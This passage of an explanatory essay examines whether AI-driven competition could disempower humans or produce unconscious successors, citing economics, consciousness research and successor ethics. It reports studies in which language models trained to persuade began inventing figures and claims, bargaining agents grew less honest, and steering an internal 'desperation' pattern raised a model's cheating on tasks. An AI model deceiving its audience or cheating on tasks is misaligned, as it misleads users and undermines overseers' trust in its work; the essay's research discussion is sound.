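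Firms can reach this outcome without wanting it, through a multipolar trap in which they give up human judgment to keep up with one another. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI systems order stock and set prices within seconds. Training a skilled worker also takes years, while copying a trained AI system takes only more hardware. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such requirements apply to machines. And if students expect machines to translate contracts soon, fewer of them learn to do it, and firms that can't find translators then have to use machines.

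Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of economic disempowerment. In the mild form, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but machines do most of the buying and selling, and human wishes shape less and less of the economy. The musical families were in this position, with more concerts every century but a shrinking share of the world's wealth. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to buy necessities because AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

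#### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Until now, ideas, customs and songs have spread only when people copied them. A good recipe spreads partly because it feeds the families who cook it. Harmful ideas spread too, but a cult that starves its members eventually has no one left to spread its beliefs. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread no matter how much it harmed people.

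Their example is Sydney, the emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting now make other companies' models take on the character. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. It's also a weak example of culture escaping human taste, since people's fascination with the character made it famous.

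Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger argument about the state. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have had reasons to educate those people and give them a say. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. They cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government that taxed AI firms and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

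The evidence from rentier states isn't conclusive. Norway has had a huge oil income for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and it still needs Norwegians to work. Pensioners are a more encouraging case. They contribute little labour, yet they do well in most rich democracies, largely because they vote. But the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and a machine or its owner would have no similar reason to look after people.

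#### How the losses feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues think even a healthy state might not rein in an economy that no longer served people, because each system's influence on the others can spread the damage as easily as contain it. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to sway governments and public opinion, and AI companies already have a reason to lobby against rules that would reduce their profits.

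Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone a basic income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it instead restricts what AI systems may publish, it gains power over what citizens read, which it could misuse. A country that forgoes AI's economic gains to protect its people may fall behind countries that don't, so such protections need international agreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

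*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar arguments, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If AI instead stalled when it could do half of what people do, firms and governments would still need people for the other half.

### Reasons to expect people to keep their place

#### Comparative advantage

Economists who doubt that machines could make people useless often appeal to comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and Anna can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while Anna gives up only one. Everyone gains if Anna cooks and the machine writes, so, by this argument, she will always have something to do.

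This is correct, but Anna's earnings depend on how scarce machines are. If there are few and an hour of machine time rents for $1,000, a machine-cooked meal costs $50 and Anna can charge nearly that much. If firms keep building machines until an hour costs $2, a machine-cooked meal costs 10 cents and Anna earns 10 cents an hour. She can still buy a meal with an hour's work, so she is no worse off than if she cooked for herself.

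That leaves out the ingredients, though, which take land to grow, and machines can't make more land. If a farmer can earn more by covering his fields with solar panels for a data centre, food becomes more expensive while Anna's wage stays at 10 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that she has something to sell, but not that she can live on what it earns. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. They still had a comparative advantage, but tractors had made their work worth less than their feed.

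The optimists' best answer is that machine time may stay scarce. Chips and power stations take years to build, and if people keep finding valuable things for AI to do, an hour of machine time could stay expensive for a long time. Alexander's point about copying is the main reason to doubt that the scarcity would last.

#### Ownership

People could also live on what they own. To see who would gain, suppose a country has 100 households that share the work equally. It produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners of capital. Then machines take over all the work, output rises to 1,000 units, and owners receive all of it.

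| Capital owned by the household | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| An average share | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| A tenth of an average share | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| A fiftieth of an average share | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.60 | 0 |

If output grows tenfold, even a household with a tenth of the average holding ends up better off. But most countries have many households with almost nothing, and these are ruined unless somebody gives them a share.

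Owners also have to keep what they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid technological change. The English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, but lost it to entrepreneurs. That is good evidence that owners can lose power relative to others, but most of those families stayed comfortable for generations. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raise the worse possibility that people might become too weak to defend their property.

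Nordhaus's estimate also implies that shares in the firms that invent AI may pay less than investors hope, because inventors keep so little of the value they create. Nordhaus suggested that the technology bubble of the late 1990s came partly from investors overestimating how much inventors would keep. He estimated that the new firms of that decade could expect to capture about $400 billion of value, while their market value rose by close to $6 trillion. A household that wanted to live on capital would do better to own the machines, the power stations and the land.

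#### Demand for people

People may also keep wanting things from other people. A football fan doesn't want to watch robots, however well they play, and many patients would rather have a human nurse. Andreessen's claim that human wants are endless doesn't on its own show that human work will stay in demand, because machines could also meet the new wants unless people want human work in particular.

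Some of this demand will surely last, but people can't live on it unless it brings in money from the rest of the economy. Suppose the people of a village earn their living by cutting one another's hair and playing in one another's bands. They also need electricity, and to pay for it they must sell something to whoever runs the power station. If the owners of machines like live music, they will hire the bands, and the village will do well. If the owners prefer recordings, or machines own themselves, the village will struggle to pay for power. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that human company is as safe from replacement as it looks, since AI systems can offer patience and affection at any hour and some people already have AI partners.

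So each objection depends on a condition under which people would do well: machines are scarce, capital is widely held and its owners can keep it, or rich customers want human work. That markets have served people so far doesn't imply that any of these conditions will hold.

### What models learned from simulated customers

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that where markets already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. Researchers can study this before full automation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

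El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. For sales, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote a pitch. For elections, it turned a real candidate's biography into a campaign statement, and for social media, a news story into a post. They instructed the model each time to stay faithful to the source. It wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In one variant, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

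After training, the model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. If training had not changed its persuasiveness, the trained model would have won 50 percent of the contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Harm | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
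| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
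| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the trained model's output described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80 instead of the reported 78.

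The changes look more dramatic in the abstract, which reports them as relative increases. Qwen's 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media means that about 49 posts in 1,024 contained a figure that wasn't in the story, up from about 17. The increase is real, but a commenter on Language Log's post had some reason to complain of "spurious precision". The abstract also combines results that don't belong together. It sets a 6.3 percent gain in sales beside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points made misleading claims only 5.7 percent more often. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the reported harms come from Qwen.

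"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what El and Zou measured. GPT-4o flagged any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, whether or not it could mislead anyone. Populist language, which meant phrases like "take back" or "the system is broken", is even harder to count as a harm, since some voters and candidates believe the system is broken.

The simulated audience is another reason for doubt. El and Zou gave its members short biographies, some of which describe film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex and income, the trained models again won more often, and misleading sales claims and populist language again increased. But unsupported figures in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, so how much dishonesty the training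 produced depended on the audience.

El and Zou tested one result on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and they chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people, at least for sales. But the participants only read the descriptions and didn't buy the products, so they had no chance to discover a false claim, such as a case described as silicone that wasn't.

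That limits what the experiment can show about markets. A real seller who lies may face returned goods, bad reviews, a rival who points out the lie and, in the United States, action by the Federal Trade Commission. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims. Their set-up is closest to Alexander's coffee drinkers, who fall ill without learning why. The experiment shows that when buyers can't check claims, selecting the most persuasive ones tends to select some falsehoods too, even if nobody asks for them.

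#### Later experiments

Two 2026 experiments with quite different designs support the same conclusion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a model made something up. They trained the models by rewarding them only for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror started at 10 percent, the smaller of the two main models raised this belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

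Wei and colleagues also found that honest methods, such as logical argument, were associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, and the training strengthened several dishonest ones. The models also became worse at recognising when they had made something up, so some of the falsehoods may not have been deliberate. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable methods, honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods. It made the models more honest for a given level of persuasion, but didn't remove the tension between honesty and persuasion. In a market, it would be up to a regulator or a watchful customer to penalise dishonest methods.

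*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes something closer to a multipolar trap. The researchers had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The lowest price the seller would accept was always below the highest the buyer would pay, so any deal left the pair better off. Training the models to make money got them better deals and made them less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the two haggled more aggressively instead of settling into cooperation. This favoured the seller, and the pair's combined gains fell below those of the untrained pair. Since every deal produced a gain, the loss must have come from deals that fell through.

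The opposing theoretical case comes from work on markets with several AI providers. *Moloch's Bargain* studies what happens when one model pleases an audience, while *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies what a user can achieve by consulting many models, each with its own bias. Suppose one company's model favours one drug firm and another company's model favours a rival. A patient who consults both may learn as much as she would from a model designed only to serve her health. The result assumes that some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to the patient's own. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different aims, when companies can tailor their models to each user.

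This is a good reason for optimism about competition, but it fails if every company's bias points in the same direction, because then no mix of them cancels out. Companies that sell different drugs have opposing biases, whereas companies that all earn more when people talk to their models for longer share the same bias. The theory doesn't contradict El and Zou's experiments, because nobody in their simulated audience had access to an opposing seller's rebuttal.

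### Jobs, and what each side should expect

Neither camp's prediction has come true yet, and the early evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

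Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but their earnings and hours didn't change, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

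The two findings are compatible. Firms can hire fewer graduates without cutting anyone's pay or hours, and the Danish surveys ended in 2024. The American decline may also have other causes, such as higher interest rates. Either camp could cite either study, but both studies concern tools that still need people to use them, and the dispute is about what happens when machines no longer need people.

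Employment may be a poor early sign of whether markets will keep serving people. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a model in which wages first rise and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If machines learn to draw up building plans in a minute, for example, builders become the bottleneck and can charge more until machines can build too. Andreessen could cite the rise in builders' wages as proof that he was right, but it would also fit Alexander's prediction of a temporary surplus.

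Other measures should separate the two judgments sooner. If Andreessen is right, people whom machines replace should keep finding new work, and labour's share of output should stay near its long-run 60 percent even as AI does more. If that share falls, his view could still be right about human welfare as long as people own enough to keep buying. Household spending would then hold up, and food, housing and energy would become easier to afford.

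If Alexander and Kulveit are right, household spending should shrink as a share of the economy while firms sell more to one another. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and whether laws become too complex for people to follow. Researchers could also track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, since Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state implies that voters will lose influence as it falls. Land should expect the same changes as Alexander, but would welcome them.

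Household spending could also be misleading for a while. A country that is building data centres as fast as it can spends a larger share of its income on construction and a smaller share on everything else, as it would in a railway boom. Households later benefited from the railways through cheaper travel and freight. Pessimists predict that the data centres will mostly serve other data centres, and that the household share won't recover.

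## Whether the winners of competition would be conscious or matter morally

If machines end up running most of the economy, it matters whether they experience anything. Most people think a thing without experiences can't be well or badly off, so a galaxy full of them would be worth little more than an empty one. The founders of e/acc seem to agree, and they expect conscious minds to win. Bostrom fears competition may favour minds that experience nothing.

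In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) explains consciousness by example. If you pinch the back of your hand, the sting you feel is conscious. You don't experience the mental processes that shift your posture when you meet a friendly stranger. Those processes also guide what you do, so at least some useful mental work happens without experience.

### The zombie claim

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Verdon and bayeslord write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that nobody needs to worry about creating "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". They don't explain why, but one could argue that consciousness probably helps an animal cope with new situations, so a mind without it would cope worse and lose. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's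 energy, and evolution rarely keeps organs that use a lot of energy and do nothing. The animals we are most confident are conscious, such as mammals and birds, are also among the most flexible.

For competition to favor conscious winners, consciousness must do something useful that no unconscious process can do with fewer resources. Evolutionary history is evidence only that consciousness is useful. Feathers help birds fly, but airliners do without them because engineers can use materials that birds can't grow. Even the usefulness of consciousness is uncertain, since some traits are side effects of others. Bones are white because of the minerals that make them hard, and the whiteness does nothing for the animal.

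The founders' account of consciousness also fits badly with the claim that conscious minds would outcompete zombies. They describe consciousness as a "phase transition" that happens once intelligence has enough scale, as ice forms once water is cold enough. If that were right, highly intelligent zombies couldn't exist, so conscious minds would have none to outcompete. If zombies can exist and merely do worse, more scale doesn't guarantee consciousness. Verdon and bayeslord also write "conscious/higher-level", as if the two words meant the same thing. On that reading, they claim only that smarter minds beat less smart ones, which doesn't show that the winners would have experiences.

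### Bostrom's outsourcers

Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" begins by arguing that evolution's record of producing better things is weak evidence that such progress is typical, and weaker evidence that it will continue. He points out that any creature able to ask about this record must live on a planet where evolution produced thinking creatures. Even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would look back on what seemed to be steady progress.

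He then describes how competition could remove consciousness without anyone choosing that outcome:

1. People become able to run minds on computers, either as copies of human brains or as new designs.
2. Human brains can't easily swap parts, because each one stores what it knows in its own way. Minds on computers could adopt common formats, so they could buy a skill from a supplier.
3. A mind that rents the best arithmetic module does its accounts more cheaply than one that works them out for itself. The same becomes true of writing letters, and eventually of making decisions.
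4. Some minds keep doing these things themselves because they enjoy it, like people who grow their own vegetables. They pay more for each task, and their share of the economy shrinks.
5. In the end the economy consists of modules that trade with one another. If consciousness belonged to whole minds and not to the modules, it has disappeared.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the winners stay conscious but lose what makes their lives good. He suggests that humour, art, dancing and play may have spread partly because they showed potential mates and allies that someone had energy to spare. Employers who could inspect a mind's code, or test a thousand copies of it, wouldn't need such displays to judge its quality. The minds that multiplied fastest might then spend their lives on dull, repetitive work.

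In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a society with technology far beyond ours and no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children." He offers this as a possibility, not a forecast. He argues that minds organized like ours may be the best design for something made of neurons, but that we have no good reason to think they are the best design for everything.

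The philosopher Susan Schneider (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. She points out that most advanced AIs would probably share certain instrumental goals, none of which requires consciousness, so an AI redesigning itself might not keep it.

The way people learn skills gives this some support. A learner driver has to attend to the clutch, the mirror and the road, while an experienced one can drive home and remember almost none of the journey. If consciousness mostly handles what habit can't, a machine with enough ready-made habits might need very little of it. The best e/acc reply is that competition keeps producing situations nobody has a habit for, because rivals keep inventing new tricks. This reply is weaker for an economy that has run out of new technology to invent.

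In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), posted about two weeks before "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander imagined an economy in which agents that sacrifice any profit for a principle died out long ago. The remaining agents are perhaps tiny, very fast and run almost entirely on reflex. He found one faint hope. From outside, their trading might look like a new kind of physics, and patterns in it might start to copy themselves and evolve, perhaps into thinking creatures who never learned that they were made of transactions. Alexander warned readers that the post descends into "total crackpottery", and nothing in it shows that such creatures are likely. The idea resembles the e/acc view that firms and states are organisms, so both camps have considered whether an economy could have a mind even if its parts experience nothing.

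### What the theories of consciousness imply

Whether competition would favour consciousness depends on what consciousness is, which researchers disagree about. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) sorts the main theories by how detailed a description of a system you would need to tell whether it is conscious. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to competition.

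| What consciousness depends on | Example | What competition would have to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Outward behaviour | Behaviourism | Nothing beyond the behaviour itself |
| The algorithm | Global workspace theory, higher-order theories | Minds that share information widely and monitor their own thinking |
| Physical causes inside the hardware | Integrated information theory | Chips whose parts constrain one another directly |
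| Staying alive | Anil Seth's biological view | Systems that must maintain themselves to survive |
| A body in an environment | Enactivism | Robots that learn by acting in the world |

Competition rewards good results at a low price. A customer who buys a translation sees the text and the price, but not what happened inside the translator. So consciousness will spread only if the feature it depends on improves the results or lowers the price.

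Few researchers accept behaviourism, the view that behaviour is all that counts. If it were true, zombies would be impossible and the founders would not have to prove that the winners are conscious. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain and have trained themselves never to show it, and a behaviourist would have to deny that they are in pain.

The e/acc claim is most plausible if consciousness depends on the algorithm. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work at once without our noticing, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it wins a competition to be sent to all of them. If a child runs into the road while you are driving home and planning dinner, your eyes, hands and memory all start dealing with the child. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious mind must keep track of its own mental states. Chandaria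 and colleagues argue that a generally intelligent system needs much the same abilities, because it has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, judge whether its approach is working, and change it if not.

That is a good reason to think the features these theories associate with consciousness are useful, but it doesn't rule out alternatives that work as well. Chess programs beat grandmasters by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does. Bostrom's modules could perhaps use a simple scheduler to route messages, without anything like a human workspace.

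If consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, competition could much more easily produce unconscious winners. Ordinary computers move data between memory and processor, so their parts hardly constrain one another, whatever program they run. According to integrated information theory, such a computer could exactly simulate a human brain and have almost no experience. An unconscious winner could therefore run the same algorithm as a conscious mind on a standard chip, without needing a cleverer one.

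Hardware could also support the founders' case, and it makes the best sense of their word "thermodynamic". Moving data takes a lot of energy, so engineers are developing chips that compute inside the memory, as the brain seems to do on about 20 watts. If energy costs push firms towards such chips, competition might favour hardware that integrated information theory counts as more conscious. But this would be luck, and the advantage would disappear if someone found a cheaper conventional chip.

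On the biological views, the conditions Alexander fears most could make machines more like living things. Chandaria and colleagues think that nothing is at stake for today's AI systems, since a failed coding test doesn't threaten a model's existence. A machine that had to earn its own electricity or be switched off would have more at stake, and fierce competition might create a great many of these. Seth and others who tie consciousness to living bodies would probably say that having to pay for electricity is no substitute for having a metabolism.

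Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which means that it feels like something to be that mind. The two are easy to confuse, and phenomenal consciousness is the kind that matters morally. Access is obviously useful to a mind, but the theories disagree about whether feeling comes with it, so evidence that access helps minds compete doesn't settle the zombie claim.

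### What studies of AI systems add

AI companies train their systems for performance and try to run them cheaply, so these systems are early examples of what competitive pressure produces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2023 researchers compared AI systems with the leading theories of consciousness. They concluded that none of the systems was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was.

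More recent findings, which Chandaria and colleagues review, give the founders some support. A 2026 study by Gurnee and others found that a small set of representations inside a language model behaves rather like a global workspace. Many parts of the model can use its contents, it holds only a little at a time, and it settles on one reading of ambiguous input all at once. Another study, by Urbina-Rodriguez and others, found a core of components that jointly carry information none of them carries alone. The core was absent before training, and disabling it hurt performance much more than disabling other components of similar size. So training for performance can build the kind of structure that some theories connect with consciousness, even if no one intends it to.

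But these models learned from human writing, and they may have copied features of human minds that another kind of training wouldn't produce. Chandaria and colleagues raise this worry about a third finding, from a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study found internal patterns that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the one for desperation raised how often the model cheated on tasks from about 5 percent to about 70 percent, so the pattern clearly affects its behavior. But the researchers found the pattern by having the model write stories about people with emotions, so it may reflect what the model learned about humans rather than what a capable mind needs.

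A better test would start with systems that have never seen human text and train them on varied, unfamiliar problems. If a workspace still appeared, that would be evidence that it is useful in its own right. Researchers could then compress each system into the smallest one that performs as well, as a company would to cut costs. If compression kept removing the workspace, Bostrom's argument would look much stronger, at least on theories that use a workspace as the criterion for consciousness.

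*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Sometimes it did, and it named the concept. The paper concludes that this is arguably evidence of access consciousness but doesn't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness.

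*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) goes further and claims to rule out consciousness in current language models because they don't keep learning as they are used. Few researchers would accept a proof on a question this unsettled. If the argument is right, though, it helps the e/acc side a little. Machines that keep learning would be more valuable, so companies have a strong reason to build them, and the argument would not rule out consciousness in those machines.

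Chandaria and colleagues also show how much the verdict on current systems depends on theory. They combine the views with a weighted average,

$$P(\text{conscious}) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,p_i$$

where $w_i$ is how likely you think it is that row $i$ of the table is the right one, and $p_i$ is how likely the system is to have what that row requires. They filled in the evidence as an optimist about language models might, and then as a sceptic might. With equal weights, the optimist's answer is about 40 percent and the sceptic's is 0.5 percent. If the optimist puts 80 percent of the weight on the first two rows, the answer rises to 79 percent, and if most of it goes on the last two, the answer falls to about 10 percent.

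Chandaria and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate a method and don't measure anything. The optimist's answer almost exactly equals the total weight on behaviour and algorithms, because the optimist thinks language models meet nearly all the criteria in those two rows and almost none in the others. Someone who shares the founders' confidence about future minds is mostly expressing confidence in one family of theories.

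Schwitzgebel thinks we won't find out which theories of consciousness are right before we have built thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is in dispute. He cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 60 percent by 2100. If he is right, customers can't ensure that machines are conscious either. Many people would pay extra for a companion that enjoys their company, but if they can't tell whether it does, sellers will compete to make machines that seem to enjoy it.

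The essay *Consciousness* argues that a being that has never suffered can't know what suffering is, so it can't think well about ethics. That may be true, but competition won't necessarily reward such knowledge. A colour-blind man can run a successful paint shop if he knows which colours his customers buy. A machine could likewise learn what people do when they are in pain, and profit from that knowledge without ever feeling pain itself.

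### Poor and glad to be alive

If the founders are right and the winners are conscious, Alexander's fear about crowded minds becomes a fear about what their lives would be like. Hanson, whose forecast so alarmed Alexander, has the most developed account of those lives.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world of ems, detailed copies of particular human brains running on computers. If an em can earn $2 an hour and the hardware costs $1 an hour, somebody will make another copy, and this will continue until wages are close to $1. Ems therefore earn barely enough to keep running and spend most of their waking hours at work. Many are copies made for a task that takes a few hours, then ended or retired to a much slower speed.

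Hanson thinks that most of these lives would still be worth living. An em on subsistence wages is never hungry, cold or ill, and putting its office in a virtual palace costs almost nothing. Employers would copy the few hundred people who are best at their work, and such people tend to like working. Most people in history were poor by our standards, yet few seem to have wished they had never been born. Hanson compares ending a copy after an afternoon to forgetting that afternoon, since a nearly identical em goes on living.

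Whether a very large number of modest lives is better than a smaller number of rich ones is a question of values. If 10 billion people had lives containing 50 units of happiness each, and a trillion ems had lives containing one unit each, the ems would have twice as much happiness in total, but each person would be 50 times as happy as each em. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it repugnant to conclude that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, but no theory of population ethics avoids this conclusion without accepting something else that seems wrong.

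The more serious problem is that ems may say they like their lives even if they don't. Suppose half the candidates for copying will agree only if they expect to be happy, and the other half will agree regardless. After a few rounds of copying, nearly all the workers will be of the second kind. They will say they are glad to go on, but they would say so even if they were miserable. Natural selection has done something similar to us, since people in terrible pain are often still afraid to die.

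Hanson's best answer is that brains are too complicated to redesign quickly, so ems would stay close to the people they came from, and their contentment would mean roughly what ours does. He also expects the age of ems to be replaced by something else after only a year or two, though it would seem much longer to ems, most of whom would think much faster than we do. So his answer is a reason to worry less about the first stage of Alexander's story, but not about the later stage, in which minds edit themselves.

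### A worthy successor

Some people would welcome the replacement of humanity even if no human brain were copied. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for machines to succeed them instead of resisting it. He considers it hard to dispute that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain power. He thinks we can choose how to regard the result, and that we could see these machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

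Children are an imperfect comparison for machine successors. The comparison is appealing because parents don't usually want their children to stay weaker than they are or to obey them forever. But we know a great deal about what a child will be like, including that she will almost certainly have feelings, and parents don't normally expect their children to dispossess them. Even if the most intelligent agents will gain power, we can't infer from that which of many possible machines they will be.

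Daniel Faggella, an AI analyst and writer, pays more attention to that choice. He calls a machine a worthy successor if it is so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His proposed main requirements include consciousness and the ability to keep developing new powers and forms of life. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it, and thinks we should care more about the flame than the torch.

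This view doesn't imply acceleration, although people often confuse the two. If only some machines would be worthy, building whatever is fastest is a poor way to get one, and Faggella wants governments to coordinate so that nobody rushes to create an unworthy successor. Someone who agreed with him and doubted the zombie claim would have a strong reason to slow down.

### Loyalty to humans

Yudkowsky replies to hopes like Sutton's that human values are fragile. Imagine a successor that keeps everything we value except our dislike of boredom. It might find the single most pleasant experience and repeat it in billions of minds until the stars burn out. These minds would be conscious and happy, but most of us would think something had gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky would be glad of a future full of strange people with minds unlike ours, living interesting lives, but he expects that machines won't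 create one unless they start from something like human values.

The disagreement is still partly factual. If Taylor is right that values change as a mind learns, a successor that began with curiosity and affection may be more likely to end up with values we would admire than one that began with only a wish to grow. Even conscious winners might not protect consciousness. If they have to compete, and an unconscious design can do their jobs for less, they may build their own replacements, as we may be doing now.

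The philosopher Bernard Williams made a different objection in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better off without us. Williams thought that if someone wanted to help them because their reasoning was sound by some impartial standard, it would be appropriate to ask that person, "Which side are you on?" We don't think a mother must prove that her son matters more to the universe than other children before she may rescue him. On this view, we may also stand by humanity simply because we belong to it.

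A defender of worthy successors can answer that loyalty has limits. A mother may save her son first, but she may not sacrifice a thousand other children to send him to a better school. People have used loyalty to a race or a nation to excuse ignoring everybody else, and some philosophers think loyalty to a species is no better. Williams would probably reply that we can refuse to be cruel to other creatures without agreeing to die out for their sake.

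These arguments divide people within each camp as well as between them. As Truthdig reports, Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if unconscious machines replace us, while Verdon wants to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars". Verdon suspects that his opponents are attached to humanity in its present form, but many of the best known aren't. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander our potential. By his own standard, Verdon, an e/acc founder, should be alarmed if he became convinced that unconscious machines would win. If Bostrom became convinced that the winners would be conscious and flourishing, he would have one less reason to fear them. Land would have no reason to change his mind either way, as long as intelligence kept growing.

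Even if both camps agreed that the winners would be conscious and live well, they could still disagree about what happens to us. Loyalty to our species would be only part of the disagreement. It would be wrong for machines to kill eight billion people for the same reason it would be wrong for us to kill eight billion conscious machines, and a wonderful future wouldn't obviously make up for it. Loyalty becomes the whole issue only if nobody is harmed. Suppose that over several centuries people freely chose to have fewer children, and the last person died in comfort among machines that remembered humans fondly. Sutton could be content with this, and perhaps Verdon could too. Others would feel a loss, as some people do when a language dies out, even if the last speaker's grandchildren happily speak another.

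Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggested in a 2021 paper that loyalty of this kind could require giving up very little. They compared two worlds. In the first, all the resources go to minds that benefit from them far more than we do. In the second, those minds get 99.99 percent and humans get the rest. The second world is almost as good for the new minds and enormously better for us. A worthy successor might well agree to it, and even most people who care more about consciousness than about humanity could accept it. But the human share is safe only if somebody can protect it for a very long time from minds that have ten thousand times as much.

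## Whether competition can be steered, and whether steering is worse

A human share of the future, like the clean water in Alexander's lake example, is safe only while somebody can enforce it. Verdon and bayeslord think that anyone strong enough to steer a civilization would steer it badly, however good their intentions. Alexander admits this might happen but still wants a Gardener. Several arrangements fall between unrestrained competition and a world ruler, and the AI companies started trying some of them in 2026.

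### How a centre can fail

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* lists several weaknesses of control from the top. One is that planners use crude models of a chaotic system, in which small errors of measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose $x$ is the number of fish in a pond, as a share of the most it can hold, and next year's share is $4x(1-x)$. Next year's share is low if the pond is nearly full, because food runs out, or nearly empty, because there are few fish to breed. If a warden counts 40 percent when the true share is 40.1 percent, he will forecast 30 percent for ten years later, when the pond will be almost full.

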